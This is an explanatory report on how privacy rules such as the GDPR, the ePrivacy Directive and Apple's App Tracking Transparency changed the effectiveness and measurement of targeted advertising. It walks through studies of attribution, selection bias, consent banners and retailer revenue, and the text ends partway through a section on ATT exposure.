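# How much does restricting personal data reduce the power of persuasion systems?

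## What does personal data do for a persuader, and how is its contribution measured?

Personal data is information that relates to an identifiable person, such as an email address, a browsing history or a guess at someone's income. Online advertisers use it to decide who sees which ad, political campaigns use it to choose which voters to contact, and chatbots gather it in conversation. All three run persuasion systems, which select people, messages or both to change what people buy, believe or do. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, and Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) now limit the supply of data. Since April 2021, ATT has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and sites.

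People knowingly supply only part of this data. *Appendix F* of the UK Competition and Markets Authority's study of digital advertising (2020) separates data that people volunteer, such as a date of birth typed into a profile, from data that companies observe, such as clicks, and data that companies infer. For example, a company can use an internet address to estimate a person's rough location, then use census figures for that location to infer their education, income and ethnicity. It may therefore hold an income estimate for someone who never stated their income.

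### Four uses

The best-known use of personal data is targeting, or choosing who sees a message. An advertiser can show ads to people who recently visited its site (retargeting), or train a model on past customers and look for similar people.

Tailoring, which many papers call personalisation, means using data to change what a message says to a given person. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a meal-kit company with two versions of an ad, one of which includes a toddler. Sending parents the version with the toddler is tailoring, while sending either version only to busy people is targeting.

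Advertisers also use data to control when and how often a person sees an ad. The usual tool is the frequency cap, a limit on how many times one person sees the same ad. A cap requires very little knowledge of a person's tastes, but it does require a way to recognise the same person or device again.

Finally, personal data helps companies measure how well their ads work. A company that can connect an ad on one site to a purchase on another can count results, drop the ads that fail and aim the next campaign at people like the buyers. The competition authority considered platforms' ability to collect data outside their own services very important for measurement.

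A rule can remove one of these uses and leave the rest. IAB Europe's *TCF Policies* (2025), the advertising industry's framework for collecting consent, lists creating advertising profiles, using those profiles and measuring ad performance as separate purposes. If a person refuses profiles but accepts measurement, the advertiser can still count sales but is less able to pick likely buyers.

### One ad, from shop visit to purchase

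An invented shopper, Ana, looks at a pair of running shoes on a small shop's website. The shop has installed the Meta Pixel, which Meta describes as a snippet of code for tracking what visitors do on a site, and the code sends Meta a record of the visit. The shop can also send such records from its own server. Meta's *Conversions API End-to-End Implementation* says the records are most useful when matched to Meta user IDs. Once Meta makes the match, it can connect the previously anonymous visit with Ana's Instagram account.

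On Tuesday Ana opens Instagram. Meta already knows which accounts she follows and what she taps. This is first-party data, which a company collects on its own service. Monday's visit is offsite data, which a company collects about people's activity on other companies' sites and apps. A model uses both to estimate how likely Ana is to buy, an auction compares the shop's bid with its rivals', and Ana sees an ad for the shoes she looked at the day before. She sees the ad again on Wednesday, clicks on Thursday and buys on Friday, and the shop's code reports the purchase.

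Meta now credits the ad with the sale. Its *Conversions API* guide lists measurement, attribution and optimising ad delivery among the uses of these reports, so Ana's purchase also helps determine who sees the shop's ads the following week.

Without offsite data, Meta could still show Ana shoe ads because she follows running clubs, and it could still count her click. But it would have no record that she had visited the shop before seeing the ad or that she bought something afterward.

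Whether data counts as first-party or offsite depends on which company holds it and whose definition is used. Monday's visit is first-party data to the shop and offsite data to Meta. For ATT, Apple defines tracking as linking data from an app with data from other companies' apps, sites or offline properties for targeted advertising or its measurement. That definition excludes data a large company gathers across its own services. In *Appendix G* of the same study, the competition authority deliberately included tracking across several properties with one owner, because users may not know who owns what. A limit written in Apple's terms therefore restricts a company with many popular services less than one written in the authority's terms.

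### What counts as success

Persuaders report several outcomes that are far from equivalent. The weakest is the click-through rate, the share of an ad's showings that lead to a click. It is easy to record and needs no offsite data, but a click doesn't always lead to a purchase, and some buyers never click.

An attributed conversion is closer to what the seller wants. A conversion is the action the persuader is after, usually a purchase, and attribution is a rule for deciding which ad gets the credit. Under a common rule, seven-day last-click attribution, an ad gets the credit if it was the last one the person clicked and the purchase followed within seven days. Ana's purchase qualifies, and it would even if she had already decided to buy on Monday.

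An incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without the ad. Nobody can observe whether a conversion by Ana was incremental, because she either saw the ad or she didn't. Researchers can estimate incremental conversions only for groups, by comparing people who could see the ad with similar people who could not. Dividing the advertising spend by the number of customers gained because of the ad gives the cost per incremental customer, the figure a seller should care about most.

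Political campaigns and many chatbots have no purchases to count, so researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement and compare the answers of those who received the message with those of a randomly chosen group who did not. The difference is the message's incremental effect on belief rather than on purchases. This measure comes closest to persuasion in the ordinary sense, but a change in belief measured minutes after someone reads a message may not last until polling day.

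### Buyers who would have bought anyway

Suppose an advertiser uses data to pick a targeted group, and that a second group is chosen without data. The figures are invented.

| | Buy with the ad | Buy without the ad | Added by the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted group | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| Untargeted group | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5 points |

Among people who saw the ad, the targeted group bought 3.3 times as often (5 ÷ 1.5), but the ad's effect was only twice as large (1 ÷ 0.5). The data did make the ad more effective, but much of the difference in purchases came from selecting people who would have bought anyway.

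Accounting for the cost of the ads can reverse the ranking. Suppose it costs $100 to show the ad to 10,000 untargeted people and $300 to show it to 10,000 targeted ones. Targeting costs slightly less per buyer, including those who would have bought anyway ($0.60 against $0.67). But the targeted ad caused 100 purchases and the untargeted one caused 50, so each purchase the ad caused cost $3 with targeting and $2 without it.

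A cruder comparison sets targeted people who saw the ad against untargeted people who did not. Write $Y_1$ for the purchase rate with the ad, $Y_0$ for the rate without it, $T$ for the targeted group and $U$ for the untargeted one. The gap splits into two parts:

$$Y_1(T) - Y_0(U) = \underbrace{Y_1(T) - Y_0(T)}_{\text{effect of the ad}} + \underbrace{Y_0(T) - Y_0(U)}_{\text{selection}}$$

With the figures above, 5 − 1 = 1 + 3, so three of the four points are selection, the difference between the two groups before either saw anything. Better data enlarges the selection term, even if the ad does nothing, because the model gets better at finding likely buyers. Wang, Yin and colleagues, most of them at Yahoo Labs, called the practice of aiming at likely buyers to make ads look effective "smart cheating".

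Real campaigns show the same pattern. *How Effective Is Targeted Advertising?* (Farahat and Bailey, 2011), a set of Yahoo slides, measured searches for the advertised brand in 22 campaigns that had shared the Yahoo front page in pairs. Visitors who arrived on even seconds saw one advertiser's ad, and those who arrived on odd seconds saw the other's. Among people who had not seen the ad, 0.923% of the targeted group searched for the brand, compared with 0.093% of everyone else. The ad raised the search rate by 0.026 percentage points in the targeted group and 0.002 in the rest. A naive comparison put the lift at 891%, but it was under 5% after correcting for selection bias.

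In their published 2012 paper, Farahat and Bailey estimated that the ad's effect on brand searches was about twice as large in the targeted group, and found that ignoring selection overstated the lift from targeting by almost 1,000%. The factor of two is a loose estimate, because the measured effect on targeted people in the slides ranged from a 26% fall in searches for one advertiser to a 31% rise for another. The tenfold difference between the groups before any ad is much harder to attribute to noise.

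### Last-click attribution against 2,226 experiments

If attribution overstated every campaign by the same proportion, it would do little harm, because advertisers could apply a single discount. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, tested how closely attribution tracks experimental results on Meta's platforms. They used 839 large tests that American advertisers ran between November 2019 and March 2020. Some tests compared several strategies, and most measured several outcomes, such as page views, items added to a basket and purchases, so there were 2,226 pairs of an experiment and an outcome. For each pair, they compared incremental conversions per dollar with the conversions per dollar that seven-day last-click attribution reported.

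R² measures the match. It equals 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average for every campaign. Last-click attribution scored 0.19. A model trained on the experiments to correct the attributed numbers, using campaign settings and overall results as well, scored 0.88 on campaigns outside its training data.

On average, the last-click figure was 1.33 times the incremental one. The ratio was 1.2 in e-commerce, 1.5 in retail and 2.0 in travel, so a single discount would not correct the figures in all three sectors. Last-click figures were more useful for go-or-stop decisions than an R² of 0.19 suggests, because they still ranked campaigns in roughly the right order. For purchase-type outcomes, with the median campaign as the threshold for success, last-click attribution disagreed with the experiment on about 19% of campaigns, compared with about 12% for the model.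 Most last-click errors were failed campaigns counted as successes.

These figures probably make attribution look more accurate than it usually is. People open Instagram to browse, so a click there followed by a purchase is fair evidence that the ad had an effect. A person who types a shoe brand into a search engine and clicks the first sponsored link was probably going to buy anyway, and Gordon and colleagues warn against applying their result to search ads. Attribution was much less accurate for TikTok's own advertising. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of new users that TikTok credited to its paid advertising with the number that experiments showed the advertising had brought in. In the eight published comparisons, the credited number was between 2.8 and 4.3 times the number from the experiments.

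*Close Enough?*, an earlier study by the Meta team (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), tested whether detailed personal data could correct for selection without an experiment. It used 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, which is more than most advertisers can get. Two statistical methods, one of them using deep learning, failed to recover the experimental results. For purchases and similar outcomes, the median experimental lift was 6% and the median error was 62 percentage points.

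### Ways to build a comparison

The cleanest design is the randomised holdout, in which the platform withholds the ad from a random group of eligible people chosen before the campaign starts. In the Meta tests, the median holdout was 10% of the audience. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains why the group has to be chosen beforehand. Splitting buyers at random afterwards doesn't measure the ad's effect, because the split is unrelated to who saw the ad. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't is biased, because the platform chose to show it to likely buyers.

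Some people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't open the app or because a rival wins the auction. Researchers therefore compare the whole test group with the whole holdout, then divide the difference by the share of the test group who saw the ad. If the groups differ by 0.76 points and 76% of the test group saw the ad, the effect on those who saw it is one point.

A holdout of this kind measures the effect of the ad. To measure what the data contributes, researchers must also randomize whether the system may use the data when it chooses whom to reach. One large experiment at Meta did this with offsite data.

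Platforms rarely let outsiders do that, so much of the evidence comes from natural experiments, which use a change imposed from outside in place of random assignment. Yahoo's even and odd seconds were one, and a new privacy law is another. Researchers usually study a law with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a retailer's monthly sales from online ads fall from 100 to 85 in Europe after a law takes effect, and from 100 to 95 in the United States, where the law stayed the same. The estimated effect of the law is a fall of 10, and the other 5 is attributed to changes that affected both places. This assumes that European sales would have followed the American trend without the law, which nobody can check directly. A recession in only one of the two places would violate that assumption.

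A privacy rule often restricts the measurement of ads as well as the ads themselves, a problem most natural experiments don't have. If the shop can no longer tell Meta about Ana's purchase, recorded conversions drop even though she still bought the shoes. Randomisation doesn't fully solve this, because a platform's holdout test counts only the purchases the platform can see. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) treats some claims of lift as impossible to confirm or refute once enough of the signal is lost. After a privacy rule takes effect, the retailer's own sales records are better evidence than conversions from an ad dashboard.

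### What ad prices measure

Many studies of privacy rules have no sales data. They use ad prices or revenue per impression, which is what a publisher or app earns each time an ad is shown. In one example, summarised by Competition Policy International, the UK authority found that publishers earn less when they cannot use third-party cookies (small files that let an outside company recognise the same browser on many sites).

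The price advertisers will pay depends on what they believe the ad does. In the invented example, an advertiser who counts buyers would bid 3.3 times as much for a targeted person as for an untargeted one. Without the data, that bid falls by 70%, while the ad's actual effect per person falls by 50%. Bids can also fall because advertisers can no longer see results and grow cautious, even where the ads work as well as before.

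Prices can also understate how much data contributes to persuasion. If all advertisers lose the same data at once but keep their budgets, they still bid against one another for the same space, so prices may hardly move while the ads become less effective.

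## What happened to advertising when European law restricted tracking?

The European Union began restricting online tracking long before the GDPR. Its 2002 Privacy and Electronic Communications Directive, or ePrivacy Directive, allowed websites to use cookies only if they gave visitors clear information about them. It also restricted web bugs, invisible one-pixel pieces of code that track visitors from page to page and record how far down they scroll. The United Kingdom, Italy, the Netherlands, France and Germany brought the directive into national law between December 2003 and June 2004.

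Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, compared how banner ads performed before and after those dates, using 3.3 million survey responses from 9,596 campaigns that ran in ten countries between 2001 and 2008. For each campaign, a market research company had randomly chosen about half of the people the advertiser was targeting to see the ad, and showed the rest a placebo, usually an ad for a nonprofit. A pop-up survey then asked how likely they were to buy the product. Goldfarb and Tucker counted "likely" and "very likely" as an intention to buy, so the difference between the two groups in the share who intended to buy is the ad's effect on stated intent.

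The new laws changed who was in the targeted group but not this random split. A car maker that could no longer see who had been reading about cars had to target a less suitable audience, and the experiment then measured the ad's effect on that audience.

Before the laws, 40.7% of Europeans who saw the ad intended to buy, compared with 37.7% of those who saw the placebo, a difference of 3.0 percentage points. Afterwards the figures were 37.7% and 37.5%, a difference of 0.2 points. Outside Europe, the difference was 1.6 points before and 1.7 after. The decline is smaller in the main estimate, which adjusts for differences between campaigns and for the trend outside Europe. Without the laws, an ad in Europe would have raised purchase intent by 2.63 points, and the laws reduced that by 1.71 points, or 65%. An advertiser would have had to buy 2.85 times as many ads to get the same increase in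 intent.

That 65% is a rough figure. The 95% confidence interval around the 1.71 points runs from about 0.3 to 3.1, so the loss could have been small or close to total. People in the placebo group were about as keen on the products after the laws as before, so advertisers had lost little of their ability to find interested people, but they were less able to find people whose minds an ad could change.

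The decline in ad effectiveness followed the location of the website, as we would expect if the laws caused it. Goldfarb and Tucker looked at people who browsed across borders. When Europeans visited sites outside Europe, which the laws did not cover, the effect of ads rose from 1.8 to 3.0 points. When people from elsewhere visited European sites, it fell from 3.2 points to slightly below zero. If Europeans had just grown tired of online ads, we would expect the effect on them to have fallen on sites outside Europe too.

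### Which ads lost most

The loss was concentrated on sites whose content reveals little about their visitors. Someone reading a cruise site is probably interested in cruises, and an advertiser can know this without tracking. A news site attracts people with many different interests, so the advertiser needs another source, such as tracking, to learn what a visitor is interested in.

| Type of site or ad | Effect on purchase intent without the laws (points) | Change under the laws (points) |
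|---|---|---|
| General sites (news, games, web services) | 5.8 | −5.9 |
| Specialised sites (travel, parenting, cars) | 2.2 | −0.9, not significant |
| Plain banners | 2.5 | −1.8 |
| Ads with video, sound or interaction | 3.0 | −1.5, not significant |
| Small ads | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| Large ads | 2.3 | +0.1, not significant |

On general sites, the effect disappeared entirely. Large ads showed no measurable loss, perhaps because they get attention from people with no prior interest in the product. The contrast between plain and media-rich ads is weaker than the table suggests, since the two estimates do not differ significantly from each other.

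The laws also reduced the effect of ads on recall, but by less. Goldfarb and Tucker estimate that seeing an ad in Europe raised recall by 10.3 points before the laws, and that the laws reduced this effect by 3.1 points, or 30%.

### Why stated intent is weaker evidence than purchases

More than a third of respondents said they were likely to buy the product, far more than the share who will buy something after seeing one banner. The survey appeared in a pop-up window, only people willing to fill it in took part, and nobody checked what they bought.

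Goldfarb and Tucker's conclusion that the laws made ads less effective requires only a positive link between stated intent and purchases, which earlier research supports. Using 65% as the size of the loss in sales also requires that an extra point of intent led to as many extra sales after the laws as before. If tracking had mainly found people who were choosing between two cars, a point of intent among them probably led to more sales than a point among casual readers, and 65% would understate the lost sales. If many of the people it found had already settled on the advertiser's car, 65% would overstate the loss. Purchase records would settle the question, but the directive made them hard to use. Linking an ad to a later purchase in a shop makes the data identifiable, and the company then needs the person's explicit consent.

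Only one campaign in Goldfarb and Tucker's dataset was running when a law took effect, so the study compares different campaigns. The ads may also have changed in ways nobody recorded, although the share of expensive formats such as video did not shift in Europe relative to elsewhere. Goldfarb and Tucker did not know which campaigns used tracking, or how each company interpreted an ambiguous law. Some companies stopped collecting data unless people had consented first, while others thought it was enough to let people opt out. Executives at two large European companies estimated that obtaining explicit consent cost around 15 euros per user, including administration and incentives.

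### The GDPR and the number of trackers

The EU voted in 2009 to require opt-in consent for cookies. Under the GDPR, which came later, consent only counts if people give it through a clear affirmative act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes are not enough. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, counted the trackers on 294 publishers' sites from May 2017 to December 2019. The number of trackers grew everywhere, but less at publishers subject to the GDPR. By the end, the law had reduced the count by about four trackers per publisher, or 14.79%, relative to the comparison group. Earlier studies, which covered only the first months after the law took effect, had found a drop followed by a rebound.

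The trackers that disappeared were mostly those that collect and share personal data. The law had little effect on advertising trackers, which matter most for persuasion. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, the structure of the tracking business changed little, though the law may have left it with fewer and larger companies. If advertisers kept most of their tools, a small change in advertising results after May 2018 is weak evidence of how much those tools helped.

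### Lost sales and unrecorded sales

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied data from 1,084 companies that measured their websites with Adobe's analytics software. The sample covers almost 4.4 billion page views and $750 million in revenue a week, according to a policy brief on the research from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. After the GDPR took effect, recorded page views and recorded revenue from EU users both fell by 12%.

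Adobe's figures leave out purchases by people who refuse analytics cookies, so the recorded fall of 12% is probably an upper limit on lost sales rather than an estimate of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 4% fewer people buy after the law, and that 8% of those who still buy refuse measurement. Recorded purchases are then 0.96 × 0.92 ≈ 0.88 of their old level, a fall of about 12%, but only about a third of that fall is lost sales. Goldberg and colleagues had to separate the same two effects in their data.

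Some of a website's revenue also doesn't depend on advertising. Visitors who arrive by clicking a display ad or a marketing email are a better test of the law's effect on advertising, because companies use personal data to choose who receives these ads and emails. In a 2022 summary, Goldberg and colleagues described the early reductions in page views and revenue from these visitors as small, but warned that the losses might grow with stricter enforcement.

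### How refusals change the average of those who remain

When some people drop out of the data, those who remain can also look more valuable. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, show how this happened at a company that works for many of the largest online travel agencies. When someone searches for a flight on one agency's site, the company predicts whether she will buy there. If that looks unlikely, it sells space on the page to rival agencies, which pay for each click. The company recognises people by their cookies, so anyone who refuses cookies disappears from its records and never sees its ads.

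The researchers compared travel sites in five EU countries with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia between April and July 2018. Under the GDPR, the company saw 12.5% fewer cookies and 10.7% fewer searches in Europe, and its ads got 13.5% fewer clicks. But the remaining cookies were easier to follow. The share that turned up again four weeks later rose by half a percentage point from about 6.0% before the law, an increase of roughly 8%.

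Nobody had to change their browsing for this to happen. Some people were already protecting themselves by deleting cookies or using software that replaced them, so the company saw a new person at every visit. An invented example shows what happens when these people can simply refuse:

1. A site records 100 cookies. Eighty belong to 80 ordinary visitors, eight of whom return within four weeks.
2. The other 20 belong to five people who clear their cookies and visit four times each. None of those cookies is ever seen again.
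3. The site's measured return rate is 8 out of 100, or 8%.
4. The law takes effect and the five people refuse. The site now records 80 cookies, of which eight return, so the rate is 10%.

In general, if a share $r$ of the cookies disappears, the average of any quantity $v$ among the remaining ones is

$$\bar v_{\text{remain}} = \frac{\bar v - r\,\bar v_{\text{refuse}}}{1-r}$$

This is higher than the old average $\bar v$ whenever the cookies that disappeared were below average. In the example, $r$ is 0.2, the average return rate is 8%, and the rate among the lost cookies is zero, so the new average is 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 10%.

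The example also shows that the share of cookies lost can overstate the share of people who refused. The site lost 20% of its cookies, but only five of its 85 visitors, about 6%, refused. The 12.5% loss in the travel data may likewise correspond to a smaller share of people.

The return rate would also rise if occasional visitors, who have less reason to trust a site, refused tracking. Aridor and colleagues found signs that both groups refused, with stronger evidence for people who clear their cookies. On one large site that introduced a proper consent request, the share of cookies with only one search fell by about 13%.

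### Higher bids for the same people

After European law restricted tracking, clicks on ads fell, but rival travel agencies gradually raised their average bids by about 12%. Aridor and colleagues explain how that could happen without the ads becoming any more effective. For example, five people might click on an ad and three of them buy. If one of the buyers blocks cookies, the advertiser can link only two purchases to its ad and calculates a conversion rate of 40%. Once the law lets that buyer refuse tracking, she no longer appears in the records. The advertiser then sees two purchases from four clicks, a rate of 50%, and is willing to pay more per click. But the ad now reaches only four of the five people, and two purchases follow it instead of three.

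Bids rose slowly, as they would if advertisers were learning from improving conversion figures. If bids had risen because fewer people were available to advertise to, they should have jumped at once, since advertisers set their budgets daily. New advertisers are also unlikely to explain the rise, because the number of bidders fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues still call their evidence on the cause inconclusive.

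The effect on revenue is uncertain. Clicks fell by 13.5% and bids rose by 12%, which together would suggest a loss of about 3%. The direct estimate is a loss of about 15%, but its confidence interval runs from a loss of nearly a third to a gain of 5%. The estimate covers one intermediary's revenue, and publishers' losses also depend on where advertisers move their budgets.

The company's predictions held up better than its click count. Despite having less data, its algorithm did not become significantly worse at separating people who would buy from people who would not. Many of the cookies it lost were misleading anyway, and it kept the longer histories. But the test was short, and the company trains its models on a moving window of recent data, so in the first weeks they were still learning partly from searches made before the law took effect.

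### When asking for consent produces more data

A consent rule does not necessarily reduce the data a company can use. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2022) studied this in *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR*, using an experiment at a large telecommunications provider with operations in Europe. When the provider asked for consent as the GDPR requires, customers allowed it to use more of their data than before, though the increase varied by type of data. After they gave these permissions, the provider's sales rose and its marketing became more effective.

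The result agrees with Goldfarb and Tucker's, but here the amount of data increased, and persuasion increased with it. The result doesn't isolate the effect of what the provider learned from the data, because the permissions may also have allowed it to contact customers who were glad to hear about offers. A telecommunications company also has an advantage that most trackers lack, because its customers know it and pay it every month, while the usual consent notice on a travel site never names the advertising intermediary.

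### Banner design and the number of refusals

Most websites ask for consent through a cookie banner, whose layout the site's owner chooses. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, measured how much the layout affects people's choices. They had 563 Chrome users in the United States install a browser extension that put its own banner on the sites they visited. Participants first went to 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. For each person and site, the extension picked one of six designs at random. Where possible, it passed the person's choice on to the site, so the choice had real consequences.

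With a neutral banner that showed every option, 61% of people accepted all cookies during normal browsing, 14% rejected them all and 22% closed the banner without choosing. On sites they were assigned to visit, where they paid more attention, 65% accepted and 24% rejected.

Hiding the "reject all" button behind a settings page cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points (about three quarters) on the assigned sites and by 9.4 points (about two thirds) in normal browsing. Hiding the "accept all" button cut acceptance by more than 40 points in both settings. Changing the order of the buttons or greying some of them out changed acceptance by less than four points.

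How a site treats people who close the banner matters as much as the buttons. American sites usually count closing as acceptance, although 52% of participants believed it meant rejection. Under the GDPR, inactivity is not consent. If visitors behaved the same way on both kinds of site, an American site with the neutral banner would therefore lose data on about 14% of them, and a law-abiding European site would lose data on about 36%.

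Many people's preferences are weak enough that a banner's design can decide whether they accept tracking. In slides from February 2026, Farronato and colleagues estimate that 45% of users clearly prefer to accept and 18% to refuse, while the other 37% have weaker preferences. The participants in the banner experiment were all American, but Lin (2026) reports a follow-up survey in which Europeans gave similar answers about privacy and the banners they preferred. The EU's Digital Services Act now restricts manipulative designs, and newer EU rules also limit some uses of profiling and political advertising.

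### What patchy compliance does to the estimates

The GDPR is an uneven experiment in restricting tracking because sites handled consent differently. A site that hid its "reject all" button could ask every visitor for consent and still track nearly all of them, and some sites never asked. Aridor and colleagues give the example of two multinational travel sites. One introduced a consent request, and cookies from its European visitors fell sharply, while the other ignored the rules and showed no comparable drop. For many sites, the researchers could not tell whether the site had asked for consent or ignored the rules.

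The 12.5% loss is therefore an average over sites that applied the law and sites that did not. If sites with half of the European cookies had asked for consent properly and the rest had done nothing, the loss on the sites that asked would have been 25%. Including sites that did not apply the law makes its estimated effect smaller, in this study and in the studies of trackers and revenue. Estimates of the GDPR's effect on advertising in 2018 are thus lower than the effect of a fully enforced GDPR, and lower still than the effect of withholding the data altogether.

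The comparison groups also weaken the estimates. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* notes that multinational companies often apply EU rules worldwide to avoid running two systems. Even sites intended for audiences outside the EU cut some of their connections to technology vendors after the GDPR. A comparison with those sites misses any effect the law had on both groups.

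## What happened when Apple made tracking opt-in?

Apple wrote one consent request for all iPhone apps and could remove any app that didn't use it. Under the GDPR, each website designed its own request, and some sites never showed one.

The request controls access to the Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a random code that Apple assigns to each device. Every app on a phone could read the same code, so companies used it to recognise one person across many apps. Before April 2021, apps had this access unless the owner turned it off in the phone's settings. Since ATT arrived with iOS 14.5, a version of the iPhone's operating system, an app must first ask permission through Apple's prompt. If the person refuses, or the app never asks, Apple withholds the code.

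### What a refusal switches off

Suppose the shoe shop that Ana visited also has an app. She clicks its ad on Instagram and buys the shoes in the app. If she allows tracking, Meta can use her IDFA as follows:

1. Before showing the ad, Meta learns from other companies which apps she uses, and guesses that she might want running shoes.
2. After the purchase, the shop's app sends Meta a record of the sale with her IDFA attached. Meta finds the same code among the people who clicked the ad and matches the sale to it.
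3. Meta's model treats Ana as an example of a buyer and looks for similar people to show the ad to.

If someone refuses tracking and then buys something after clicking an ad, Meta cannot match the sale to the click, so its model has one fewer buyer to learn from. When most people refuse, targeting can get worse even for those who allow tracking, because the model learns from both groups together.

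Meta filled part of the gap with modelled conversions, statistical estimates of how many people bought after refusing to be tracked. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline in targeting to both the missing offsite data and the missing matches.

Meta keeps its first-party data when a user refuses tracking. Apple gives each company a second code, which is the same across that company's own apps but useless elsewhere, as Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) explain in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*. Meta can therefore still follow a person from Facebook to Instagram. Apple also forbids fingerprinting, which is recognising a phone by its technical details. But many of the 1,759 British apps in a study cited by Kraft and colleagues could still collect those details.

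### How many people refused

Apple publishes no official figure for how many people allow tracking. According to press reports and analytics firms, 80–85% of the people who saw the prompt refused tracking. Industry estimates of the consent rate from September 2021 range from 12% to 25%.

Kraft and colleagues counted billions of ad impressions rather than people. In the United States, ATT cut the share of Apple traffic that companies could track from 73% to 18%. The GDPR, by comparison, reduced the travel-advertising company's cookies by 12.5%.

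ATT is also a cleaner natural experiment than the GDPR because apps have little room to interpret it. They can choose when to show the prompt and what reason to give, but they cannot redesign it or ask again after a refusal. Apple enforced the rule from the start, while European regulators often took years to enforce the GDPR. And because the rule covers only Apple's devices, Android users can serve as a comparison group.

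ATT took effect gradually as people installed iOS 14.5, with a jump in installations in early June, when Apple began urging them to update. Any effect should therefore build up over several months.

The refusal rate also depends partly on how Apple words the prompt. In August 2026 Apple agreed with Germany's competition regulator to drop "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" from the prompt, including the word "track" (Tsai 2026, *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*). Belfiore (2026) reported in *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps* that a revised European prompt would come with iOS 27.2 and be mandatory in five countries. If more people accept the new prompt, researchers will have a second natural experiment, this time on the effects of increased tracking.

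### Ads aimed at buyers and ads aimed at clickers

An advertiser on Meta chooses what each campaign should maximise. A campaign that maximises purchases on the advertiser's own site needs offsite data, because Meta has to learn who bought, while one that maximises clicks needs only data from inside Meta's apps. Aridor and colleagues compared the two kinds of campaign within the same advertiser, before and after ATT.

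The study used weekly data on ad spending, impressions, clicks and conversions from an analytics company whose clients share their data. The working paper covers 2,220 advertisers, and the published version covers 1,221. In purchase campaigns, the reported cost per conversion jumped by about 25% roughly six weeks after ATT began, as iPhone owners were updating their phones, and eventually rose by 50%. The increase reflects both purchases that no longer happened and purchases that Meta could no longer track.

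The researchers therefore switched to the click-through rate, which Meta can still measure under ATT because it counts clicks in its own apps. The rate for purchase campaigns fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to the rate for click campaigns, a 37% drop from the starting rate of 1.4%. The published figure is 36.6%. The two kinds of campaign had followed similar trends until ATT.

Comparing campaigns by the same advertiser controls for differences between companies and for any algorithm change that Meta made to all campaigns at once. It does not control for changes that affected only purchase campaigns, and Meta did change its recommended set-up for advertisers who targeted iPhone users. Those changes were a response to ATT, so they belong in an estimate of ATT's effect, but they mean that the 37% is not the effect of missing data alone.

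Another weakness is that both kinds of campaign bid in the same auctions. If purchase campaigns could no longer recognise the most promising people, click campaigns may have reached more of those people at a lower price. That would have raised the click campaigns' click-through rates, and the measured gap would overstate the damage.

Clicks are also an odd measure of campaigns that weren't designed to get them. Some of the lost clicks probably came from people like Ana, who had already looked at the product and might have bought it anyway. The advertiser would lose few sales along with those clicks. But incremental sales might equally have fallen by more than clicks did, if the people who still clicked were less likely to buy.

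Advertisers apparently thought purchase campaigns were still worth running despite the damage from ATT. Before ATT, about 93% of campaigns on Meta aimed at conversions outside its apps, and afterwards advertisers moved hardly any of their Meta spending to click campaigns.

Advertisers did move some of their spending to Google. Meta initially had 73% of the average advertiser's online budget. Among advertisers that depended most on Meta, Google's share of spending rose by 4.8 percentage points relative to other advertisers, while TikTok's did not change significantly. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* notes that Google could still collect data on what people did on its own search engine, YouTube and Maps.

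### Revenue at shops that relied on Meta

To find out whether worse ads meant fewer sales, Aridor and colleagues used a second dataset from Grips Intelligence, a company that collects Google Analytics records from online retailers. The working paper used 1,801 retail sites and the published version used 773. The researchers calculated the share of each retailer's revenue in the year before ATT that came from visitors from Facebook or Instagram. They then split the retailers at the median share and followed both halves for 18 months after ATT launched.

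In the 2024 draft, the more dependent half had about 22% fewer orders and 39% less revenue than it would have had if it had followed the other half's trend. The 39% seems to be a slip. The draft estimates the effect on the logarithm of revenue as −0.463, and

$$e^{-0.463} - 1 \approx -0.37$$

so the fall is 37%, the figure in another 2024 version of the working paper. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 54%. The published paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* in the journal *Management Science*, replaces the single figure with a range of 8% to 40%, depending on the method. The range is the better summary, and its width shows how much the answer depends on the choice of comparison.

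These falls are relative to less dependent retailers. In the raw data, revenue stopped growing at the more dependent retailers while it kept rising at the others. If sales at a typical less dependent shop grew from 100 to 159 while a more dependent one stayed at 100, the estimate would be a 37% fall, although the second shop sold as much as before.

The average also gives small and large retailers equal weight. The draft's estimate for small retailers, those with below-median revenue, is a 68% fall. Among large retailers, the more dependent ones did 17% better than the rest, but the difference is not statistically significant. Large retailers account for most of the revenue in the sample, so total sales fell by much less than the average suggests, if they fell at all.

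### What "more dependent" means

The median retailer in the draft got only 1% of its revenue from visitors who came from Meta, so a shop that got 2% counts as "more dependent." Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues (2025) use a finer measure, grading every American advertiser on Meta by its exposure to ATT.

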